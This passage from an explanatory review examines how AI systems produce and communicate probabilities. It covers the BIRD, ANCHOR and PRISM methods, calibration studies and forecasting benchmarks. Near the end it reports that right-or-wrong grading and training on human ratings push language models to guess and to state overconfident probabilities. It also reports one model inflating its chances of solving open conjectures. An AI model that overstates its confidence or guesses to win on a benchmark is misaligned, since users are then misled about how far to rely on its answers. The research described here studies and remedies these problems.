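The opposing view is that some probabilities are features of the world. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, gives the example of a coin with the same face on both sides, which always lands the same way whatever anyone believes about it. For Kim, a machine learns an objective probability only if its estimates almost always equal the true probability and it is assured that they do. Under some basic assumptions, Kim proves that a machine can meet this strict standard if and only if it can observe the probability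 directly, which roughly means counting the frequency in the true population. The cases need not be independent, but the process that generates them must stay the same. A machine with complete records could learn what share of a fleet of turbines failed last year, but it would have no record of next week's failures.

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026) sets two conditions for learning a true probability. The machine's estimate must converge to it, and the machine must be able to derive this convergence from its records. Statisticians usually obtain convergence by assuming that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Kim and Kang call this circular, because the assumption already contains the structure that the machine is supposed to learn. They prove that both conditions can be met for the probability of a sentence in a finite,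 idealised body of text. This setting is very different from mission-critical ones that involve turbines or patients.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kim writes about objective probabilities "if any", and Kim and Kang leave open whether such probabilities exist. Höltgen agrees that every forecast assumes the future will resemble the past. They would still disagree about the clinic's patient. If the patient has a true risk, the figures of 30% and 10% can't both be right, whereas Höltgen could accept both because each is calibrated on a different set of patients. Outcome records could not settle this disagreement, so a doctor can reasonably leave it open, but the doctor should tell the patient which group the figure describes. "Of 100 people with your blood pressure, about 30 have a stroke within ten years" gives the group and the time period, which "your risk is 30%" omits.

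### How BIRD builds a probability

When a language model supplies the number, there may be no group behind it at all. The model generates a figure as text, and any reasons it adds may have played no part in producing it. Feng and colleagues designed their method, BIRD, to replace this figure with a calculation that people can follow:

1. A language model receives only the general scenario, such as whether to build a charging station at a site. It writes ten sentences about situations that favour each outcome, then condenses them into factors with a few possible values, such as traffic that is busy or quiet. The program drops factors that make no difference to the outcome.
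2. The program draws 128 random combinations that specify a value for every factor. The language model grades how likely the outcome is for each combination, on the scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
3. Each factor value gets its own probability, which starts at 75% if the value favours the outcome, 50% if it is neutral and 25% if it counts against the outcome. The program adjusts these numbers until the formula below reproduces the grades as closely as possible.
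4. For a particular site, the language model decides which factor values the description implies.
5. The program calculates a probability for every combination that fits the description and averages the results. It gives equal weight to each value of a factor that the description doesn't mention.

If pⱼ is the fitted probability for the value of factor j, the formula for a complete combination is

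P = Πⱼ pⱼ / (Πⱼ pⱼ + Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ))

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together.

Suppose the fitted probabilities are 80% for a busy road, 70% for a site close to the power grid and 25% for a site far from it. A description mentions the busy road but not the grid. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 90%, if the site is close to the grid, and 57% if it is far away. BIRD would report the average, 74%.

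A planner can learn more from this calculation than from a bare 74%. It shows that the distance to the grid could move the answer by a third, so the distance is worth finding out. Feng and colleagues tested this idea by having both BIRD and a language model propose a follow-up question for each of 250 problems. Crowd workers preferred BIRD's question 52.8% of the time and the language model's 32.8%. A planner who thinks the 80% gives traffic too much influence can also change it.

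Readers can also see the calculation's assumptions, such as the equal weight given to the two results. If nine out of ten candidate sites are far from the grid, that weighting is wrong, and the correct average is about 60%.

The formula also assumes that the two outcomes are equally likely before any factor is known, which is a serious problem for rare events. Suppose 4.8% of turbines fail each week and either of two warning signs on its own raises the rate to 30%. If the signs are independent among failing turbines and among sound ones, a turbine with both has a 78% chance of failing. The formula gives 16%, because any rate below 50% counts as evidence against failure.

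Feng and colleagues start from a more general formula that includes the base rate, then set the base rate to 50%. Fitting the factor values to the language model's grades in the third step can partly make up for this. But the number attached to a warning sign is then only a setting in the formula, and an engineer would be wrong to read it as the failure rate of turbines with that sign.

### What the tests of BIRD measured

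BIRD scored 0.59 for matching human judgements on 350 pairs of conditions, where both conditions in a pair supported the same outcome. BIRD estimated a probability for each condition separately, and the researchers checked whether the order of the two estimates matched the human ranking, which allowed ties. The score is an F1, which penalises both missed and false answers.

The score was the same with either version of Llama. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it reasoned step by step and then stated a probability, below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. When given both conditions at once and asked only to pick the stronger, it scored 0.54, so much of its weakness lay in putting separate judgements on a common scale. The fitting contributes little to BIRD's advantage, since BIRD still scored 0.57 with Llama 3.1 when the factor values were left at 75%, 50% and 25%.

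This test measured how well BIRD's estimates agreed with human rankings. If BIRD gave 90% and 80% to a pair of conditions, changing these to 99% and 98%, or to 52% and 51%, would not affect the score. An F1 of 0.59 is therefore no evidence that events with an estimate of 90% happen 90% of the time.

The other test, picking the right outcome, covered everyday reasoning and two other sets of problems. The researchers left out problems where BIRD answered "unknown" after finding no matching factor.

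| Problems | BIRD, Llama 2 | Step-by-step reasoning, Llama 2 | BIRD, Llama 3.1 | Step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events (TODAY) | 73.9% | 71.5% | 74.3% | 72.6% |
| Planning (PLASMA) | 74.0% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| Everyday reasoning (COMMON2SENSE) | 89.0% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

BIRD won four of the six comparisons, all by less than 3 points, and its largest loss was nearly 5 points. A planner who only wants the better of two options has little reason to choose BIRD for its accuracy. The reason to choose it is that the planner can check and change the calculation.

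### Factors that repeat each other

BIRD's formula treats every factor as separate evidence. Three factors at 75% each combine to 0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.25³), or 96%. This is correct if three unrelated facts point to the same outcome. But "busy road", "heavy traffic" and "many passing drivers" are three ways of stating one fact, so the estimate should stay at 75%.

Fitting can correct this for some descriptions but make the estimates for others worse. Suppose the language model's grade for a site with all three factors corresponds to 75%. The program can reproduce that by lowering each factor to 59%, with 41% for its opposite. A description that mentions all three then gets 75%, while one that mentions only the busy road gets 59%, even though both descriptions contain the same information.

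Qiu and colleagues generate many more factors than BIRD does so that fewer cases end as "unknown", but this makes repetition more likely. Their method, ANCHOR, uses a language model to group related factors and assign each group a latent variable, an unobserved condition that the factors share. For the three traffic factors, this might be "high demand". The factors count as evidence of high demand, and only high demand counts as evidence for building the station.

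Suppose demand is high at 80% of sites that deserve a station and 20% of sites that don't. Suppose also that each traffic factor appears at 75% of high-demand sites and 25% of the others. If a site starts with even odds of deserving a station, one factor raises that probability to 65% and three raise it to 78%. More traffic factors could never raise it above 80%, because that is the probability when high demand is certain.

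ANCHOR averages this result with that of a naive Bayes model, which treats the factors as independent and would still give 96%. With equal weights, the average in this example would be 87%, so more than half of the error would remain. The correction also depends on the language model detecting that the factors belong together.

On pairs of everyday conditions like those used for BIRD, ANCHOR scored an F1 of 0.606 with Qwen2.5-72B. BIRD scored 0.526 when Qiu and colleagues ran it with the same model and forced it to match at least one factor to every condition. In a separate comparison, removing the latent variables from ANCHOR lowered its score from 0.596 to 0.506. With a smaller Qwen model, the score fell only from 0.572 to 0.558, perhaps because that model was worse at finding the groups. ANCHOR also processed about a quarter as much text as BIRD. The F1 scores again measure agreement with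 human preferences, so they are evidence that the latent variables help rank conditions, but not that 78% is closer to the true frequency than 96%.

### Contributions that add up to a probability

PRISM, a method by Nan and colleagues, estimates a probability for an individual patient from separate facts about that patient. For each fact, a language model gives two probabilities, one with the fact and one without it, while a random selection of the patient's other facts stays the same. PRISM converts both probabilities to log odds and takes the difference, then repeats this for several selections and averages the differences. The average is the fact's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a team contributes to the result. PRISM then adds the Shapley values of all the facts to the log odds of a base rate and converts the sum back to a probability.

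One of the paper's examples is an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure and heart disease. PRISM compares her with a reference patient, a 40-year-old man who has never smoked and has neither condition.

| Item | Contribution in log odds |
|---|---|
| Base rate of 1% | −4.60 |
| High blood pressure | +1.64 |
| Age 82 | +1.17 |
| Smoking | +0.85 |
| Heart disease | +0.66 |
| Female | −0.08 |
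| Total | −0.36, a probability of 41% |

The woman did have a stroke. A doctor can check the entries against medical knowledge. For example, a contribution of 1.64 multiplies the odds of a stroke by about five, and the doctor can compare that figure with published studies.

PRISM can also handle factors that repeat the same evidence, provided that the language model recognises the repetition. In the traffic example, if the starting odds are even, whichever of the three factors comes first in a random order raises the probability to 75%, adding 1.10 to the log odds, and the other two add nothing. Each factor's average contribution over many orders is about 0.37, and the three still sum to 1.10, or 75%. A factor's contribution can also vary with the rest of the case, which BIRD's fixed factor values don't allow. In a test on loans, a high income lowered the log odds of default by 0.65 for borrowers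 with large loans but by only 0.26 for those with small ones.

The main tests of PRISM used real outcomes, unlike the F1 tests. The table shows the AUC for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 cases per dataset, and the event occurred in half of them. Each direct estimate is the average of ten answers.

| Dataset | PRISM | Direct estimates | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.799 |
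| Heart disease | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.810 |
| Stroke | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.803 |
| Loan default | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.555 |

PRISM's standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03, so only the difference on loans is clearly larger than chance would explain. On strokes, asking the model directly worked slightly better. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, PRISM did better than the averaged direct estimates on all four datasets, though by only 0.001 on strokes. PRISM is also slow, taking about 93 seconds per patient in the stroke data.

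The base rate doesn't affect the AUC, but it strongly affects the probability. If the doctor enters a base rate of 5% instead of 1%, the woman's risk rises from 41% to 79% while every contribution stays the same. In these experiments, the base rate came from a language model. Nan and colleagues report that PRISM's probabilities are well calibrated if the base rate is suitable, and they suggest taking it from historical records or experts. A hospital that uses the method should treat that suggestion as a requirement.

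### Whether the explanation produced the number

BIRD, ANCHOR and PRISM calculate the final probability with arithmetic that a reader can follow. Anyone can change "busy road" to "quiet road" and recompute the result. An explanation that a language model writes next to its own estimate is not the calculation that produced it, so a reader cannot recompute the estimate from the explanation. When Nan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini directly for the probability that hospital patients would be readmitted, it often gave different patients one of the same two values, 35% or 65%. For those patients, a detailed account of the illness could explain at most why the model gave one value and not the other.

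The inputs to the arithmetic are still opaque, because nobody can inspect why the language model gave high blood pressure a value of 1.64 or why it grouped two factors together. PRISM's factor contributions also explain PRISM's probability, not the one the language model would have given if asked directly. In a conventional prediction model, the Shapley values and the base value add up exactly to the model's output. A language model's stated probabilities don't have this property, so PRISM has to build a new estimate.

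These methods let the reader inspect the last part of the derivation, but whether that is enough depends on what the reader can check. A planner who knows the local roads can correct a wrong factor value, but a patient who sees five contributions in log odds probably can't correct one that is wrong.

A faithful explanation can also be useless when the case is unlike anything in the training data. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) imagine a military analyst who uses a program to identify vehicles in images. For one vehicle, the explanation highlights the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows the enemy paints different vehicles with the same pattern, so has good reason to distrust the answer. The next vehicle has a pattern that was not in the training data, so the explanation may be meaningless, and the analyst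 needs a separate warning that the image is unfamiliar. Tomsett and colleagues therefore want systems to provide both explanations and uncertainty estimates. They also note that many explanations of neural networks are hard to validate and that some fail basic checks.

### Words in place of numbers

Many forecasters avoid numbers and write that an event is "likely" or "possible". In the 1960s, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recounted what had happened when his office reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 through to 80 to 20. Kent's remedy was a table that assigned a range to each phrase:

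| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Some AI systems still work with such phrases. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program for ethical decisions that accepts either numerical or "poetic" probabilities. BIRD converts "very likely" to 100% and "very unlikely" to 0% for training, which are more extreme values than those in Kent's table. If the language model uses "very likely" for anything short of certainty, the fitting pushes the factor values too far from 50%. Feng and colleagues let users change the conversion, and anyone with outcome data could choose the values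 by checking how often events given each grade happen.

Word choice can matter too. Tomsett and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" when uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and "chance" and "probability" when it comes from randomness. An operator may therefore take "a 30% chance of failure" to be a well-established rate, even if it is based on three failures among ten turbines.

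### A 30% chance of rain

People can interpret the same probability differently. In a 2005 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about 30% of the days for which they make this forecast. A majority chose that reading only in New York. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area.

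These people understood percentages, but the forecast didn't specify what the 30% was a percentage of, so they supplied their own answer. A turbine operator could likewise read "30% failure" as meaning that a machine will lose 30% of its output. As with the clinic's patient, the remedy is to write "of 100 turbines with readings like these, about 30 fail within a week".

Some ambiguity remains even then, because someone has to decide what counts as the event. Höltgen points out that a rain forecast depends on how much water counts as rain and where the gauge stands. For the turbine, a ten-minute automatic shutdown may or may not count as a failure.

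### When a calibrated estimate misleads a careful reader

If a person understands the number perfectly, calibration helps at least by making them less likely to follow wrong advice. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested this in an experiment where people received advice from an AI system and some groups also saw its confidence. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw the confidence were more likely to follow the advice than those who did not if the system was overconfident, and less likely if its confidence was at the right level.

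People usually have information of their own, and combining it with a calibrated estimate can lead to suboptimal decisions. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person who would act at given levels of their own confidence and the AI's would also act if either level were higher. They prove that in some situations every strategy that follows this rule is worse than the best possible one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk.

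For example, suppose a monitor estimates a 4% risk of failure for each of 1,000 turbines and an 8% risk for each of another 1,000. An engineer listens to each turbine and is either worried or not.

| | Engineer not worried | Engineer worried |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports 4% | 18 of 900 fail (2%) | 22 of 100 fail (22%) |
| Monitor reports 8% | 60 of 500 fail (12%) | 20 of 500 fail (4%) |

The monitor is calibrated, since 40 turbines fail in the first row and 80 in the second. The engineer's worry is also informative, because 7% of the turbines that worry the engineer fail, compared with 5.6% of the others. But when the monitor raises an alarm and the engineer is also worried, the risk is only 4%. Perhaps a harmless loose panel often causes both the vibration and the noise.

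With a threshold of 5%, the operator should stop a turbine when either the monitor or the engineer is alarmed, but not when both are. Few people would guess this, because an operator who stops turbines when either is alarmed will naturally also stop them when both are. With the usual losses of 1 for a needless stop and 19 for a missed failure, that strategy loses 1,340 units over the 2,000 turbines, while the best strategy loses 1,240. Following the monitor alone would lose 1,680, so using the engineer's opinion still reduces losses.

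Human alignment is the condition that prevents this problem. It requires that the event never become less likely when one confidence level rises and the other rises or stays the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that multicalibration achieves this if the groups are the person's own levels of confidence. In the example, the engineer would first record whether the turbine sounded worrying, and the monitor would then report 2%, 22%, 12% or 4%. The operator could compare that number with the threshold and ignore everything else. However, the system has to collect the engineer's opinion first and needs enough past cases at each level of worry.

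It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The 2023 paper analysed about 15,000 judgements by 471 people, who guessed the period of a painting, detected sarcasm, recognised a city or estimated whether someone had a high income. On all four tasks, people ranked the cases better after seeing the AI's confidence. They did better than the AI alone only on the city task, which had the fewest violations of alignment. On the paintings, their AUC rose from 0.727 to 0.820, while the AI alone reached 0.867. Four tasks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for the theory, and the researchers advise caution.

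Their next study, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), tested the idea directly in a card game with 703 people. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

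However, the groups saw different cards, and a developer can't usually change what people see. The study also tested players who saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group but received estimates that the researchers had adjusted with data from other players. The adjustment reduced the largest violation of alignment from 20 points to 12 and improved the rate of best guesses by about 2 points. These results are the better guide to what a developer could gain, although more data might allow a finer adjustment.

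Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment lets a learner find the best strategy more efficiently. Assuming perfect alignment still helped on data from two studies with human participants, even when alignment held only in a weaker form.

### Explanations that raise confidence

Experiments suggest that explanations may make people surer of whatever they have decided, so a readable derivation may not help them notice a wrong estimate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, well below the 76% that the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. The explanation did not improve their accuracy,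 but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. When the AI contradicted a participant's initial answer, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

*The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a similar result for people who classified news articles with the help of a GPT model. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, but their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50%. The share of participants who agreed with the reference rose from 68% to 76% when the model's label matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when the model's label was completely wrong.

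Both experiments show that a user's feeling of having understood is poor evidence that an explanation works. They don't show that derivations like PRISM's fail, because neither experiment used one, with entries that people can check individually. A hospital that wants to know whether PRISM's table helps should count how often doctors reject badly wrong estimates with and without the table.

### Numbers adjusted for the reader

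According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A developer could compensate for this predictable distortion by changing the displayed number. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) tested this by calibrating a model and then adjusting the confidence that people saw, and the adjustment improved their decisions.

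An interpretable estimate should match the actual failure rate and lead operators to the right decision, but a display adjusted for how operators react may do only the second. Suppose operators react to a 2% risk as if it were 6%, and therefore stop turbines that should run. Displaying 0.5% might lead them to the right decision, but 2% of such turbines would still fail. An operator who learned to read the display literally would then run turbines that should stop, and a maintenance program that based its budget on the display would plan for a quarter of the actual failures. A developer who adjusts the display should therefore also store the calibrated estimate, and label the two so that nobody confuses them.

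## How reliable the probabilities of neural networks and language models are

An engineer can get a probability from a neural network in several ways, and the same network may give a different number with each method. The numbers can also refer to different events, so anyone who uses one needs to know which event it refers to.

### Where the number comes from

A network that sorts cases into classes calculates a score for each class, called a logit. Its output layer turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

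pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% that the case belongs to each class. Researchers often keep only the highest one and call it the network's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right. With two outcomes, the remaining probability belongs to the other outcome, so 95% confidence that a turbine will not fail means a 5% risk of failure. With more outcomes, confidence alone doesn't give the probability of each of the others. If a monitor is 60% confident that the bearing will be the next part to fail, the operator doesn't know how the other 40% is divided among the remaining parts.

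A language model applies the same formula to text. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" can serve as estimates for the four answers. Strictly, though, each is the probability that the model writes that token next. Once a model has written several lines of reasoning that end in "so the turbine will keep running", the answer "no failure" is almost certain to follow, whatever the actual risk of failure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this effect on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36, or 36 percentage points.

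Users can also ask a language model to state the probability of any event, such as "this turbine fails within a week". This works even with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it.

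A model can also estimate its own chance of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) shows a model the instructions for a computing task, asks it five times for its chance of completing the task, and averages the replies. It then has the model attempt the task repeatedly and compares the average with the share of attempts that succeed. Repeating the task lets testers measure a frequency for a single case, which is rarely possible. They can't, for example, run a turbine through the same week repeatedly.

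The remaining common method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers match, the engineer records 90%. This estimates the probability that the model would give the same answer again, which can be far from the probability of the outcome. For example, if the risk of failure is 5%, a model that always names the likelier outcome will answer "no failure" all 20 times, and the engineer will record a 100% probability of no failure.

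Agreement among a model's repeated answers also depends on what else is in the prompt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

A model's probabilities can change with the answer format. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities instead of text. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested it on 92 problems with known probabilities, written out in 365 versions. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 8 points when it had to judge a statement and 24 points when it had to choose between "True" and "False".

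Porcedda works through a decision in which a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 45. Jev's true-or-false format gives a statement a 63.2% probability of being true, so acting as if it were true has an expected loss of 36.8 and looks like the best option. A correction lowers the estimate to 40%, which makes acting as if the statement were false the best option, with an expected loss of 40 compared with 60 for acting as if it were true. The correction halved the average error to 12 points, though Porcedda fitted and tested it on the same problems.

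### Overconfident networks

A 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks generally did not. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ECE was 4.9% for a five-layer network of a 1998 design and 16.5% for a modern one with 110 layers. The modern network classified more photographs correctly, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy.

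Guo and colleagues' explanation starts with the logarithmic score, which engineers minimise during training. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can lower its score on them only by raising its confidence, and that confidence is too high for new images. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on them got worse, so a developer who watched only the error rate would have kept training. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in wider and deeper networks and in those with less regularisation (limits on how closely a network can fit its training data), but they did not claim to have proved the cause.

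Language models start out better calibrated. Developers first train them to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later training made its calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots.

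Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining favours calibration. If a model could get a better logarithmic score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, training would already have made that change. Later training usually rewards something other than this score, so it no longer pushes the model towards calibration.

A calibrated pretrained model still writes falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can stay calibrated by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, but the one date it writes will look like a fact. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's own birthday in three attempts, even though the instruction was to answer only if it knew the date.

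A pretrained model with reliable token probabilities may still state its confidence unreliably. When Damani and colleagues asked a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53.

### Stated confidence on hard questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private questions with four options each, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something no model could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

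Choosing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Its stated probabilities were nearly all either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. More reasoning helped up to a point, as GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

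ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards right answers, so part of the spread between models reflects how many questions they could answer. They also emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Since the two models in question tied at 0.103, that comparison is weak. The existence of models that answer reasonably well and still score worse than random choice is better evidence that accuracy and calibration can come apart.

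The best recent test on very hard problems found much larger errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove it. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated. Of the 87 that remained, the model solved nine, with computer-checked proofs.

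| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but the actual success rate was 10.3%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 50% every time would have given 0.25, and stating the eventual success rate every time would have given 0.093.

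The model solved nine open conjectures, which is a remarkable result, but its probability estimates would have led a mathematician to expect about 54. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often treated a plausible first step as a nearly complete proof.

The design probably exaggerated the error. The researchers asked for 100 problems that the model had at least a 50% chance of solving, so a model that could find only 20 could comply only by inflating its estimates for the rest. They also did not fix the effort spent on each problem, and longer attempts might have solved a few more. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a 51-point gap.

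The estimates were more useful for ranking, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because if the nine solved problems had been scattered at random, at least four would have landed in the top 17 about 7% of the time. Several of the nine also shared a proof idea, so they were not fully independent.

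### Forecasts of events in the world

AI systems do much better at forecasting public events. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters still led every model, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

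"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data do not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing the two are equal. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Values in that range would also be unsurprising if those systems were slightly worse than the superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from prediction-market questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, compared with 521 questions drawn from databases.

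Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are compared with a fixed human score. The Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for late 2026.

Contests with live human entrants support the trend. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of the best AI systems scored below a team of professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus in each of four quarters up to mid-2025. The difference was statistically significant in three of them. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the site's seasonal cup on 5 September 2026 against hundreds of entrants, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Luck can decide a single contest,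 but it is less likely to explain three places in the top five.

These systems are built specifically for forecasting. Cassi AI's, for example, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind such specialised systems. Developers can also rerun their systems on past questions and adjust them when the forecasts are wrong. That feedback may be why forecasts of elections and prices are much better calibrated than one model's forecasts of its own success on previously unsolved problems.

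Decision makers often need a conditional forecast, such as the chance of failure if the turbine keeps running. According to the same post, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

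### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it will score about 20 points on average. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it will score 0. A model that guesses therefore ranks higher than one that abstains, even though about 80 of its answers are false.

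Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. One of them is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Its leaderboard, run by the data company Scale AI, also shows a calibration error based on the models' stated confidence, but ranks them by accuracy. A developer who wants a high rank therefore has a reason to train a model to guess.

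The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p > t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of −2.2, so abstaining is better. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of +0.2 and is worth giving. The reasoning is the same as for the turbine, where the ratio of two losses sets the probability at which it pays to act.

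Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It doesn't fully explain why the model would give its answer a 99% probability, because the grade depends only on the answer. Such training doesn't keep the stated probability accurate, so other influences can change it. One of them, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is training on human ratings, which rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct.

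### A reward that includes the stated probability

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the number matters. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q. Write a = 1 if the answer is right and a = 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

a − (q − a)²

The first term is the usual point for a right answer, and the second is a Brier penalty on the confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to

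p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by stating a confidence of q = p, which earns p². Because p² increases with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

For the earlier guess with a 20% chance of being right, the new reward averages 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.60 if it states 100%. The ordinary reward averages 0.2 in both cases. Under the new reward, guessing with 20% confidence is still slightly better than abstaining, which scores 0, but the user can now see from the stated confidence that the guess shouldn't be relied on.

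Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the maximum score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would reward the same strategy even with the point for correctness, because the penalty has no limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0.

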